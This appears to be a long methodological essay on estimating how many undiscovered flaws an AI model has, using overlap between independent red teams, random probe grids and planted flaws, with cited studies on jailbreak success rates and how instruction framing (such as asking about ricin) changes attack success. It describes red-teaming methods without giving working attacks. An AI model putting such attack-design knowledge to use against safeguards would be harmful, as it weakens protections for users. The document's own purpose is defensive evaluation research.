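The table compares four payment rules for the invented example at $500 per flaw, the larger of the two standard bounties at DEF CON.

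| Rule | What a team earns for a flaw both teams found | What each team gains if they swap lists | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the first report only | $500 or nothing | Nothing on average | $36,000 |
| Split the payment between the finders | $250 | Nothing | $36,000 |
| Pay every valid finding in full | $500 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay a fixed fee for agreed hours | No effect on the fee | Nothing | Agreed in advance |

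One advantage of paying only for first reports is that it gives teams a reason to keep their findings secret. Splitting the payment weakens this incentive, but a team still earns twice as much for a flaw that nobody else finds. Full payment for every valid finding removes the reason to avoid common flaws and costs only $4,000 more in the example. But it also makes cheating profitable, since two teams that secretly exchange their lists can each claim all 72 flaws.

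A fixed fee is the best choice for an overlap exercise. A team gains nothing by avoiding common flaws or trading findings, and the organisers know the cost before they start. However, a team may make less effort because its fee is guaranteed. If both teams reduce their effort evenly and find only 20 flaws each, the expected overlap is 2, which still implies a total of 200 flaws but with much more uncertainty. Requiring a minimum number of hours, checked against the attempt logs, limits this problem.

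Public events often can't pay by the hour, so their organisers should pay in full for every valid finding, including duplicates, and announce this before the start. Bonuses for being first or for finding something new can wait until the teams have handed in their independent lists.

### A blind phase and then a pooled phase

The two-person software inspections that El-Emam and Laitenberger studied follow a suitable procedure, in which both inspectors examine the document independently before they meet. They can then discuss their findings freely because each has already made a list.

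A red-team exercise can follow the same order. During the *blind phase*, no team learns another team's results. When it ends, the organisers lock each team's list of findings and calculate the overlap from these lists. In the *pooled phase*, the teams read each other's findings, combine their techniques and search together. The developer should repair any flaws they find in this phase, but the organisers leave those flaws out of the estimate.

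The pooled phase takes hours away from the blind phase. If the teams in the example spend the last quarter of their time working together, each will have about 31 findings when the lists close, with an overlap of about 5 instead of 8, which makes the estimate noticeably less precise. But team B can then try team A's best techniques on the flaws team B knows most about, which is probably the quickest way to find more. An organiser who mainly wants the estimate can keep the pooled phase to a few days.

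For the blind phase, each team needs its own accounts, storage, chat and contact person, and the contact person must not be able to see the other teams' reports. Organisers should answer questions in writing, to all teams at once, and refer only to the published rules. Teams can still get feedback of the kind given at DEF CON, but only before the start and on a practice model other than the target. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different random names for each participant to spread attention evenly. Giving each team different labels for its test scenarios would also make it harder for teams to compare findings.

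Teams submit each finding as a sealed report as soon as they have written it up. The submission system records the time and stores a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file. Any edit to the file would produce a different hash. A team can add a correction later but cannot replace the original. A team that hears about a flaw in week four therefore cannot claim to have found it in week one.

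During the blind phase, the organisers reply to each submission only with a receipt. Marking a finding as a "duplicate" would tell the team that somebody else had found the same flaw. The wait will annoy some testers. Pearson and Russchen write in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, an article from the bug-bounty company HackerOne, that researchers want to know immediately whether a finding is new. The organisers should explain the delay when they recruit the teams, and paying a fixed fee makes it easier to accept.

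Some findings need action before the lists are opened. The organisers should write down in advance what counts as an emergency, such as a reliable way to get weapons instructions or access to real users' data. They should also appoint a duty officer who has no other contact with the teams. A team that finds such a flaw files its sealed report as usual and alerts the officer. The officer checks the flaw and tells a few named people at the developer, who are bound to secrecy. The reporting team is told only that its alert arrived, and the other teams are told nothing.

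The developer then repairs only the public product. A team with access to that product might notice that a prompt has stopped working, so the rules should forbid testers to probe it during the blind phase. The developer can also include the repair in a routine update and withhold the details. If users need a warning, it has to be published at once, even though the teams will read it. The organisers can then exclude that flaw from the calculation.

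### Signs of a leak

The organisers should still check for leaks after the blind phase. A late rise in the overlap is one sign of a leak, but the overlap grows faster over time even when nothing leaks. In the example, two teams working at a steady pace would share about 2 flaws at the halfway point and 8 at the end, because a flaw counts as shared only once both teams have found it.

It is more informative to calculate what share of team B's new findings each week are on team A's final list. If the teams work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, that share should stay near one fifth. If some flaws are easier to find, it will tend to start higher and fall. Suppose team B makes 10 findings a week for four weeks, and in the last week also reports the 10 team A findings it heard about. About 2 of its 10 findings match in each of the first three weeks, and then 12 of 20 do. Chance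 would produce that many matches in the last week about once in 10,000 exercises.

Smaller leaks are much harder to detect. If only 3 findings leak in the last week, 5 of team B's 13 new findings match, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Yet those 3 findings lower the estimate from 200 to 156. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, and the organisers have to rely mostly on keeping the teams separate.

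Near-identical wording is another sign of copying. Pearson and Russchen note that two reports of the same vulnerability rarely agree in language, structure or evidence. A hash comparison finds only exact copies, so organisers also need software that measures how similar two texts are. But high similarity between prompts doesn't prove copying. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of almost identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. Four groups each came from a single participant, but nine people contributed to the fifth. They caution that participants may have converged because they knew the same techniques. Shared typing errors or invented names in the teams' own explanations are better evidence of copying than a shared prompt template.

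A finding with no failed attempts before it is also worth checking. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made about 31 attempts for each successful attack. One success on the first try means little, and a team with a good new template may have several. Ten unrelated first-try successes in a week would need an explanation.

Speed alone is a poor guide to whether a team has seen another team's results, now that AI agents do much of the work. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that teams using AI solved some security puzzles faster than a person plausibly could. They recommend using activity data to investigate suspicions, but say the methods are still immature.

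Asking teams how they learned of a flaw takes less work than trying to infer it later. Jones and colleagues advise recording the source of each referral and the date on which each person appeared on each list, so that analysts can remove likely precaptures. A red-team report form can include the question "Did anyone outside your team tell you about this flaw or how to find it?" If teams receive a fixed fee, honestly answering yes doesn't reduce their pay.

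How to correct for a known leak depends on what leaked. If team B heard about 10 flaws because it had missed them, the organisers should count both teams' findings only up to the day of the leak. If a public post revealed 10 of team A's findings without regard to what team B had found, they can remove all 10 from both lists, including any that team B had already reported. In the example, this leaves team A with 30 findings, team B with 38 and an overlap of 6. The estimated total without those 10 flaws is 30 × 38 / 6 = 190, and adding them back gives 200. Removing only the leaked findings is not enough if the post also explained a technique, because team B may have used it to find other flaws. The organisers would then have to remove every flaw the technique can reach or use the lists from before the post.

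## Assigning methods, tools and instructions to teams

Teams that never speak can still produce dependent findings, because people with the same background and attack software tend to find the same flaws. Organisers can't prevent this with a blind phase, but they can influence it through the methods, tools and written instructions they give each team.

### How separate teams become dependent

Let aⱼ be the chance that team A finds flaw j, and bⱼ the chance that team B does. If the teams learn nothing from each other, the chance that both find flaw j is aⱼ × bⱼ. The overlap depends on the average of this product over all N flaws. Let ā and b̄ be the teams' average detection probabilities, and write each probability as an average plus a deviation:

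aⱼ × bⱼ = [ā + (aⱼ − ā)] × [b̄ + (bⱼ − b̄)]

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The two that contain a single deviation average to zero over all the flaws, which leaves

P(both teams find a random flaw) = ā × b̄ + C

where C is the average of (aⱼ − ā) × (bⱼ − b̄), known as the covariance. C is positive if the flaws that are easier than average for team A also tend to be easier for team B, and negative if they tend to be harder. It is zero if either team finds all flaws equally easy. The expected overlap is N times the probability above, so the two-sample formula gives roughly

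N̂ ≈ N / (1 + C / (ā × b̄))

In the earlier example with 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones, C and ā × b̄ are both 0.04, so the estimate came out at half the true number.

This result comes from research on safety-critical software, which engineers hoped to make more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that programs written this way fail independently only if every input is equally likely to expose a mistake. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different development methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), and showed that these teams' programs could, in theory, fail together even less often than independent programs would.

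Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to people searching one program for faults, which is much closer to red-teaming. They use *forced diversity* to mean requiring the teams to work differently. They also thought negative covariance was more plausible for fault-finding than for programming, because a search method can target faults that another tends to miss.

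If two equally skilled teams use the same method, aⱼ equals bⱼ for every flaw, and C becomes a variance, which can't be negative. An estimate from two such teams can therefore be too high only because of chance or an error such as a missed match. If the teams use different methods, C can be negative, which can also make the estimate too high.

Language models show the same pattern when they answer questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers to the same question were almost uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted the average error for that question and run. Across questions, however, the errors of different models had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60, because the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

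### Why the type of each flaw has to be recorded

Suppose 100 of the 200 flaws in the invented example appear in long conversations (type 1), and an attacker can exploit the other 100 by hiding instructions in a file (type 2). Each team still finds 40 flaws, but it finds 35% of one type and 5% of the other.

| Invented example | Team A finds (type 1, type 2) | Team B finds (type 1, type 2) | Expected overlap | Estimate from all flaws |
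|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 35, 5 | 35, 5 | 12.5 | 128 |
| Opposite strengths | 35, 5 | 5, 35 | 3.5 | 457 |

The covariance is 0.0225 in the first row and −0.0225 in the second. The model has 200 flaws in both rows, and each team's overall ability is the same in both. An organiser who hires two very different teams for variety and then applies the formula to their complete lists would report more than twice the true number of flaws.

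Estimating the number of flaws of each type separately removes the error. For teams with the same strengths, the expected counts give 35 × 35 / 12.25 = 100 flaws of type 1 and 5 × 5 / 0.25 = 100 of type 2. For teams with opposite strengths, they give 35 × 5 / 1.75 = 100 for each type.

The overlap in a real exercise is a whole number, which matters a great deal when both teams are weak on the same type. Two random lists of 5 flaws out of 100 share no flaws about 77% of the time. Chapman's formula then gives 35, and over repeated exercises it would average about 31 for type 2. With the 100 for type 1, the total is 131, hardly better than the 128 from the complete lists. Teams with opposite strengths do much better, because each type has one team that finds many of its flaws. Chapman's formula then averages about 93 for each type, or 187 in total. A single exercise could still easily be far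 off. For example, the estimate for a type is 107 if the teams share one flaw of that type and 71 if they share two.

Different methods are therefore useful for estimating the total, but only if the organisers record the type of every flaw. They should write down the list of types before the exercise starts, choosing types on which they expect the methods to differ. The judges should then assign each distinct flaw a single type without knowing which team found it. If the teams assigned the types themselves, team A might file a flaw under "long conversations" and team B might file the same flaw under "medical advice", so neither type's overlap would include it.

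Littlewood and colleagues had data from an earlier experiment in which 27 students checked the code of two railway-signalling programs and 36 others tested the running programs. There were 16 known faults, so the students' detection rates show how the pairing of methods would affect an estimate of the total based on overlap. If every count equalled its expected value, two code checkers would give an estimate of 13.4 faults, two testers 12.6, and one of each 17.0.

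Four of the 16 faults involved the labels for routes over sections of track. Checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%, while for the other 12 faults checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. If we estimate the number of faults in each class separately, a checker and a tester give a total of 16.0, which is almost exactly right. Two checkers still give only 14.2, because some faults within each class were harder for all checkers. Littlewood and colleagues were surprised that two classes captured the difference between the methods so well, and organisers of a red-team exercise can't count on their first list of types working as well.

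### Giving each method to at least two teams

In a *crossed design*, at least two teams use each method. With four teams and two methods, two pairs of teams share a method and four pairs don't, so the organisers can compare the overlap within a method with the overlap between methods.

The table extends the invented example. Method X finds 35% of type 1 flaws and 5% of type 2, and method Y does the reverse. In the row on separate territories, each team searches for only one type of flaw and finds 40% of those flaws.

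| Design | Distinct flaws found | Expected overlap per pair | Estimate from all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, same method | 68 | 12.5 | 128 |
| Two teams, one method each | 77 | 3.5 | 457 |
| Two teams, separate territories | 80 | 0 | None |
| Four teams, two for each method | 124 | 12.5 within, 3.5 between | 128 within, 457 between |

Giving two teams separate areas to search is the most efficient way for them to find flaws, and a developer who only wants a list of flaws to fix should probably do this. But it makes an overlap estimate impossible, because the teams have no chance to find the same flaw.

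With one method per team, the organisers can't tell whether an overlap of 3.5 arose because the model has 457 equally findable flaws or because it has 200 flaws and the methods suit different ones. The crossed design lets them tell these explanations apart. If the model had 457 equally findable flaws, every pair of teams would share about 3.5 findings, including pairs that use the same method. An overlap of 12.5 between teams using the same method therefore rules out the 457-flaw explanation.

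The organisers can also pair each team with one that used the other method, then merge the lists within each pair. Each merged list has about 76.5 flaws and covers both types equally well. The expected overlap between the merged lists is 29.3, which gives an estimate of 76.5 × 76.5 / 29.3 = 200 flaws. The estimate is this exact only because each method is as good at finding one type as the other method is at finding the other type, but merging should help whenever each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

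The comparison will miss smaller differences. If one method found 28% of one type and 12% of the other, and the second method did the reverse, the expected overlaps would be 9.3 within a method and 6.7 between methods. With four teams, chance could easily produce that gap. The estimates from those overlaps would still differ, at 172 and 238, so finding no clear difference between methods in a crossed design doesn't show that they are interchangeable.

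The main drawback is that four teams cost twice as much as two. Splitting two teams into four, each with half the hours, is a poor way to save money. If each smaller team finds half as many flaws, the expected overlaps fall to about 3.1 and 0.9, which are too small to compare.

### When assigned perspectives make no difference

People told to search differently may still find the same things. In software inspections, *perspective-based reading* asks each reviewer to read a document in an assigned role, such as the future user, the designer or the tester, so that the reviewers find different defects. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested this on 30 students in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), using requirements documents for a cash machine (29 known defects) and a parking garage (30 known defects). Five students read each document in each role, using a modelling technique specific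 to that role.

Students in the three roles did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them, or which ones. If students in one role often found a defect, students in the other roles tended to find it too, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.60. In a study this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the roles perform alike. The researchers simulated their statistical test and concluded that it could detect fairly small differences, but they simulated ten students per role for each document, twice as many as they had.

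Because several students used each role, the published data also let us compare overlap within and between roles, which is the purpose of a crossed design. Assigned roles made almost no difference to the overlap. On the parking-garage document, two readers in the same role shared 2.7 defects on average, and two readers in different roles shared 2.6. On the cash-machine document, the averages were 2.8 and 2.6, leaving out one reader whose defects are missing from the published table.

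The same data show that the crossed design can fail to reveal when an estimated total is too low. Readers of the parking-garage document found 7 defects each on average, so an overlap of 2.6 or 2.7 implies a total of 18 or 19, but the document had 30 known defects. The estimates within and between roles agreed, but both were far too low because some defects were hard to find in any role. A small gap between the two overlaps therefore means only that the methods have similar strengths.

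Assigned reading instructions worked better in other experiments. In one, summarised by Regnell and colleagues, reviewers who looked for particular classes of defect found more defects of those classes than other reviewers did, but a later replication found no such advantage. Red-team organisers can therefore expect more from real differences in tools or expertise than from asking one team to "think like a criminal" and another to "think like a careless user".

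To keep experience from distorting the comparison, Regnell and colleagues ranked the students by their experience in each role and then filled the roles in turn from the top of the lists. Organisers can do something similar by pairing teams of comparable experience and drawing lots to decide which team in each pair uses which method. If teams choose for themselves, the strongest may all pick the same method, making its effect hard to separate from the effect of the teams' ability.

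### How much variety another AI model adds

When AI agents do the searching, running the same agent again or switching to another company's model is a cheap way to get a second "team". The most detailed evidence on how much these searches differ concerns bugs in ordinary software, not flaws in AI models.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months. AI agents then searched earlier versions of the projects that still contained those bugs, and a mostly automated procedure matched the findings. On average, 57% of the findings from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another run of the same model. Each run found only 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers had fixed.

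This gap remained when Paina and colleagues compared bugs of the same type. For each of 28 bug types, they divided a run's overlap with another Luna run by its overlap with the maintainers' fixes. The median ratio was 6.3 and the lowest was 2.9. Within a type, the agent kept finding the same bugs, and most of them were not bugs the maintainers fixed.

The two-sample formula shows the size of the gap. An average Luna run reported 2,774 findings, so the overlap between two Luna runs gives an estimated total of 2,774 / 0.57, or about 4,900 bugs. The overlap between a Luna run and the maintainers' fixes gives 2,774 / 0.076, or about 36,500. Neither estimate is credible. The first is too low, because Luna reported 6,636 findings in one run when it had more time to reason, and judges confirmed about 85% of the agents' findings as real bugs. The second treats the maintainers as a team searching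 for every bug, but they mainly fix what users notice and what they have time for.

Giving teams different AI models doesn't do much to make their findings differ. Other models found about 5% of the maintainer-fixed bugs that all nine Luna runs missed, and 87% of those that all nine runs found. If the models had shared only a tendency to look for the same types of bug, that share would have stayed between 12% and 17% regardless of how many Luna runs found the bug. The agents also found similar mixes of bug types. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of their findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing branches for supported inputs made up 7.7% of their findings and 18.0% of the fixes.

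In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran one AI scanner ten times on the same version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Each run checked the same 8,115 locations in the code with the same model, gpt-5-mini, and reported between 125 and 147 of them as vulnerable. Together the runs reported 243 locations, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. The researchers didn't confirm that these were real vulnerabilities, so the numbers measure only how repeatable the scanner's results are.

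Two of the runs had an average of 134 findings and an overlap of about 79%. From these figures, the two-sample formula gives an estimate of about 170 locations, well short of the 243 that ten runs reported. The 56 locations that every run found inflated the overlap, just as the easy flaws did in the earlier example. Switching to a stronger model made little difference to the overlap. One gpt-5-mini run covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported on the same 8,115 places, nearly the same as its overlap with another gpt-5-mini run.

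The scanner's fixed parts caused a larger problem because they excluded the same vulnerabilities from every run. That version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. Only five reached the AI model, because the scanner's search rules missed 14 and its automatic filter removed two. The ten runs found four of those five, but more reruns could not have found the other 16. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of 302 locations as the number this scanner could report, not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

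Repeated scans of smaller programs also produced some findings consistently and others only occasionally. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each, and compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a scanner that their company sells. A configuration's findings usually appeared in all five scans if Snyk Code had also reported them (134 of 158). Of the 161 findings that Snyk Code had not reported, 80 appeared in only one scan.

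All 25 scans by the five configurations in this study also made the same mistake. They reported that an attacker could inject database commands through a function in one application that looked like a database query but only logged the text and returned an empty list. Unmatched false findings raise the estimate, but teams that use related models can share false findings, and these matches lower it.

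Maintainers of widely used software now receive reports of the same bug from people who have never met. In the mailing-list post *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" in Samba, an open-source program for sharing files and printers, are reported more than once. The invalid reports, by contrast, were "invalid in their own ways". In the invented red-team example, only 8 of the 72 known flaws (11%) are on both lists. Samba's higher share could mean that reporters have found most of its bugs, or that many reporters use similar AI models. The Samba figure can't be used to estimate how many bugs remain unfound, because it is a maintainer's impression and nobody knows how many people were searching.

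Studies of other tasks differ on how much it helps to choose models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear effect of model family. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

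Organisers of a crossed exercise will therefore usually learn more by comparing human-led teams with automated ones than by comparing two companies' models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges built around language models and found that automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for manual ones. An overlap estimate depends on whether the two approaches succeed on different flaws, which success rates can't show.

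Before the exercise starts, each team should tell the organisers which attack software, AI models, prompt collections and automatic filters it plans to use. If all four teams rely on the same component, its blind spots affect every pair of teams equally, so comparing overlap within and between methods won't reveal them. The organisers can then ask at least one team to replace that component.

### Wording the briefs

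The written instructions can also create dependence between the teams' findings. If team A's brief mentions long conversations and team B's mentions malicious files, the organisers may have accidentally recreated the example in which the teams have opposite strengths. If both briefs mention long conversations, the organisers may have recreated the example in which the teams have the same strengths.

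*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-team exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the harms they named, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories.

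The researchers then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 versions against five models in 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a typical factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

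More detailed instructions raised the success rate for some harms and lowered it for others. The rate rose from 16.0% to 22.7% when the instructions named a specific psychological harm instead of the subcategory it belonged to. For physical harm, the most specific instructions asked about making the poison ricin. Against GLM-5.2, one of the five target models, they succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 13.9% for instructions that mentioned only "physical harm".

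Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a success rate of 15.1%, against 18.7% for those that didn't. These two results are less reliable, because Feffer and colleagues compared five original texts that also differed in other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions themselves. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones, but they didn't vary length on purpose either.

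The study measured success rates, not whether different teams found the same flaws. Still, if a brief can change how often attacks succeed, it can probably also change which flaws a team finds. A sensible rule is to divide each brief into two parts. The first part, which every team gets word for word, covers the harms in scope, the definition of a flaw, the access, the hours and the reporting form. The second part covers how to search, and only teams that share a method get the same version. The search instructions then count as part of the method, and the crossed design can show its effect.

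If the organisers use worked examples of attacks, these belong in the second part. They may well help a team find more flaws, but an example sent to everyone gives all the teams the same starting point. Examples of outputs that do or don't break the policy can stay in the first part, since they show what counts as a failure without showing how to cause one. They should cover all the harms in scope, so that they don't draw every team towards the same one.

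The definition of a flaw has to stay in the first part even if definitions make attacks less successful. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may cause an AI model to refuse. An automated team can avoid this by leaving the definition out of its attacking model's prompt and using it only to decide which results to report.

Teams that use AI agents should also save the exact prompts they write from the brief. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, some runs used different versions of the prompt, and answers from the same run then shared part of their error, with a correlation of up to 0.65 for one model. Two automated teams that paste the same brief into their agents could become dependent in the same way, and organisers can use the saved prompts to check for this.

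## Adding randomly chosen probes and planted flaws as a check

Even a crossed design, in which at least two teams use each method, can't reveal flaws that are hard for every team to find. Organisers can add two checks that don't rely on comparing teams. They can probe a random sample of the places where a flaw could be, and plant flaws to see how many the teams find.

### A sample that ignores what the teams did

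The covariance, which measures how dependent two teams' findings are, is zero if either team is equally likely to find every flaw. No person or AI agent searches that evenly, but organisers can draw a random sample that is equally likely to include every flaw. If they randomly pick a tenth of all the places where a flaw could be, each flaw has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, however obvious or obscure it is. The covariance between the sample and a team's findings is therefore zero, even if the team found only easy flaws.

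Epidemiologists use the same idea to count cases of a disease. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retirement community where residents can volunteer for a test on Monday mornings. People with symptoms volunteer more often, so the share of positive tests is a poor guide to how many residents are ill. The staff therefore also test a small random sample of all residents, called an anchor stream.

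The design has four conditions. The staff tell residents about the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so it can't affect who volunteers. They record both negative and positive results, almost everyone they select takes the test, and the test makes no errors.

Let k be the number of cases among the volunteers, u the number of new cases in the random sample, and ψ (the Greek letter psi) the share of the population in the sample. The sample should contain a share ψ of the cases that voluntary testing missed, so the estimated total is

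N̂ = k + u / ψ

and its standard error is √(u × (1 − ψ)) / ψ. The ordinary two-sample formula is also valid here, but it has to estimate ψ from the share of known cases that turn up in the sample. Using the true value, which the staff chose themselves, removes that source of error.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) used the design in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients from five Atlanta-area hospitals had had a recurrence. Hospital reports, once checked, showed 64 recurrences. Specialists then reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 already known and 19 new.

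The sample covered 19.4% of the patients, so the formula gives 64 + 19 / 0.194, or about 162. Doerfler and colleagues refined this slightly by calculating the sampling rate only among patients who weren't already known cases, and estimated 161.5 recurrences, with a 95% interval from 130 to 204. This implies that the hospital reports had missed about 60% of the recurrences. Chapman's formula gave a similar estimate of 159, but its interval was about twice as wide, from 120 to 263.

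They also simulated a population of 10,000 people with 500 cases, in which people with symptoms were 2.5 times as likely to get tested as people without. With a 10% random sample, the estimates averaged 500 and had a standard deviation of 52, compared with 65 for the random sample alone and 89 for Chapman's formula.

### Drawing cells from a test grid

The hospitals had a list of patients to sample from, but organisers testing a model have to write their own list. A *test grid* lists every combination of harm, attack technique, language and setting that someone could probe. In the invented example, 20 harms, 25 techniques, 5 languages and 4 settings give 10,000 cells. One cell might be medical misinformation elicited through role play in Portuguese with an uploaded file.

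The organisers draw 1,000 cells with a random number generator and probe each one by a fixed procedure, such as 20 attempts by the same AI agent. These probes form the *random stream*. The organisers log the result for every cell, including those with no failures, and rerun and judge each failure the same way as the teams' findings.

Suppose each of the 200 flaws occupies exactly one cell. The two teams know of 72 flaws, and the random stream hits 7 of these and 13 new ones. The estimated total is 72 + 13 / 0.1 = 202.

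| Method (invented example) | Estimated flaws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws plus new hits divided by 0.1 | 202 | 34 |
| Random stream alone (20 / 0.1) | 200 | 42 |
| Chapman's formula | 191 | 47 |

The 72 flaws come from two lists, but the formula treats them as one. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, point out that analysts can merge any number of non-random lists this way, even if the lists depend on each other. The random stream can therefore expose errors in the estimate from the teams' overlap. When team B heard about ten of team A's findings, that estimate fell from 200 to 111. The teams still knew of 72 flaws, so the estimate from the random stream would still be 202. For the two teams with the same strengths, whose overlap implied 128 flaws, the random stream would give an estimate of 200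 on average. Gaps this large suggest that the teams' findings are dependent, although both estimates also vary by chance.

The conditions from the retirement community apply here too. The safest time to draw the cells is after the teams have handed in their lists, while the target model is still frozen. Whoever runs the probes shouldn't know which cells contain known flaws, because they might try harder there.

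Every drawn cell must also actually be tested. If the attacking agent refuses to write prompts for some harms, the organisers must record those cells as missing and find another way to probe them. If the agent refused in a fifth of the cells, and those cells contained a fifth of the flaws, counting the refusals as passes would cut the new hits to about 10.4 and the estimate to 176.

Lyles and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the size of the sample. In terms of flaws, if the teams have missed about U flaws and the organisers want a standard error of S, the sampling rate should be

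ψ = U / (U + S²)

A precise estimate requires sampling many cells. With 128 missed flaws, a standard error of 20 requires sampling 24% of the cells, or about 2,400. The organisers don't know U, the number of missed flaws, in advance, but they can make a first guess from the teams' overlap.

### Problems that a patient register doesn't have

A random stream can find only flaws that have a cell in the grid, and an attack technique that nobody has thought of has no cell. If 40 of the 200 flaws are outside the grid, and the teams find them as often as the others, the estimate falls to about 174. In that case about 14 of the 72 known flaws wouldn't fit any cell, and the organisers could tell that the grid is incomplete, but only if they had finished it before reading the teams' findings. If they add cells afterwards to fit those findings, the grid will look complete even though it still lacks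 cells for unseen flaws.

A single flaw can also cover several cells, unlike a patient, who appears on the register once. For example, the same role-play trick might work in three languages. If every unseen flaw covers three cells, a 10% sample finds about 27% of those flaws, or 35, and the estimate rises to about 419. To correct this, the organisers can probe the cells related to each new flaw and count how many it covers. They then count each drawn cell containing a three-cell flaw as a third of a flaw, which brings the expected estimate back to 200.

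A random sample can also miss every remaining flaw when there are few of them. If the teams have missed 10 flaws, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of hitting none of them. With 28 missed flaws, the chance is still about 5%. The standard error formula gives zero when there are no new hits, so the organisers should report an upper limit instead. If a 10% sample produces no new hits, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than 28 flaws remain in the grid.

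This matters most for severe flaws, which may be few. If 5 of the 128 unseen flaws involve weapons, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. Doerfler and colleagues note that the design also works with a stratified sample, in which each group has its own sampling rate and the analyst adds up the groups' estimates. The organisers could randomly sample 500 of the 1,000 weapons cells and 500 of the other 9,000 cells. The chance of missing all five weapons flaws would fall to 3%, but the standard error of the total would rise from 34 to about 46.

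An accurate test is the hardest condition to meet. Medical records will usually show whether a cancer came back, but 20 attempts at a cell can easily miss a flaw that a persistent expert would find. If the fixed procedure detects only half of the flaws in the cells it probes, the expected number of new hits drops from 13 to 6.5, and the estimate falls to 72 + 6.5 / 0.1 = 137.

The two-sample formula is more accurate if the procedure misses known and unknown flaws equally often. The random stream would then have 10 hits, of which 3.5 were already known, so the formula would give 72 × 10 / 3.5, or about 206. But the teams have probably found the easier flaws, and the fixed procedure will find those more easily too. If it detects 6 of the 7 known flaws in the sample but only 4 of the 13 new ones, the two-sample formula gives 120 and the other formula gives 112.

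*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct for a test that misses cases if its detection rate is known. The manufacturer supplies that rate for a COVID-19 test kit, but red-team organisers have to measure it themselves. They can start by running the fixed procedure on all 72 cells with known flaws. If it detects 36 of them, its detection rate is 50%, and dividing the new hits by 0.5 as well as by 0.1 gives 72 + 6.5 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 202.

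This correction has the same weakness as the two-sample formula. If the procedure detects half of the known flaws but only a quarter of the unseen ones, the corrected estimate is about 136. The best remedy is a stronger procedure. Only the choice of cells must be random, so a skilled tester or a capable AI agent can spend an hour on each cell and adapt to the model's answers, as long as every cell gets the same effort.

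False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. About 980 of the 1,000 drawn cells contain no flaw. If the procedure wrongly reports a flaw in 1% of them, it adds about 10 false hits to the 13 real ones, and the estimate rises to 302. A person should therefore check every new hit from an automated judge before the organisers count it.

### What planted flaws measure

A *planted flaw* is one that the organisers put into the target on purpose, as Mills proposed for software. If the teams find the same share of natural flaws as of planted ones, then

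total natural flaws = natural flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws found

Suppose the organisers in the invented example plant 20 flaws, and the teams find 8 of them along with the 72 natural ones. The estimate is 72 × 20 / 8 = 180 natural flaws, which would leave 108 unfound. With only 20 planted flaws, chance has a large effect on the estimate. The teams could easily have found 5 or 10, which would give 288 or 144 natural flaws.

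Planted flaws that are easier to find than natural ones cause a more serious error, because planting more of them doesn't reduce it. If the teams find 12 of the 20, the formula estimates 120 natural flaws, with 48 still unfound, when 128 actually remain. People who invent flaws for a test can easily make them too simple, since they have to think of each one and check that it works. Planted flaws that are too hard to find make the estimate too high. It rises to 360 if the teams find only 4.

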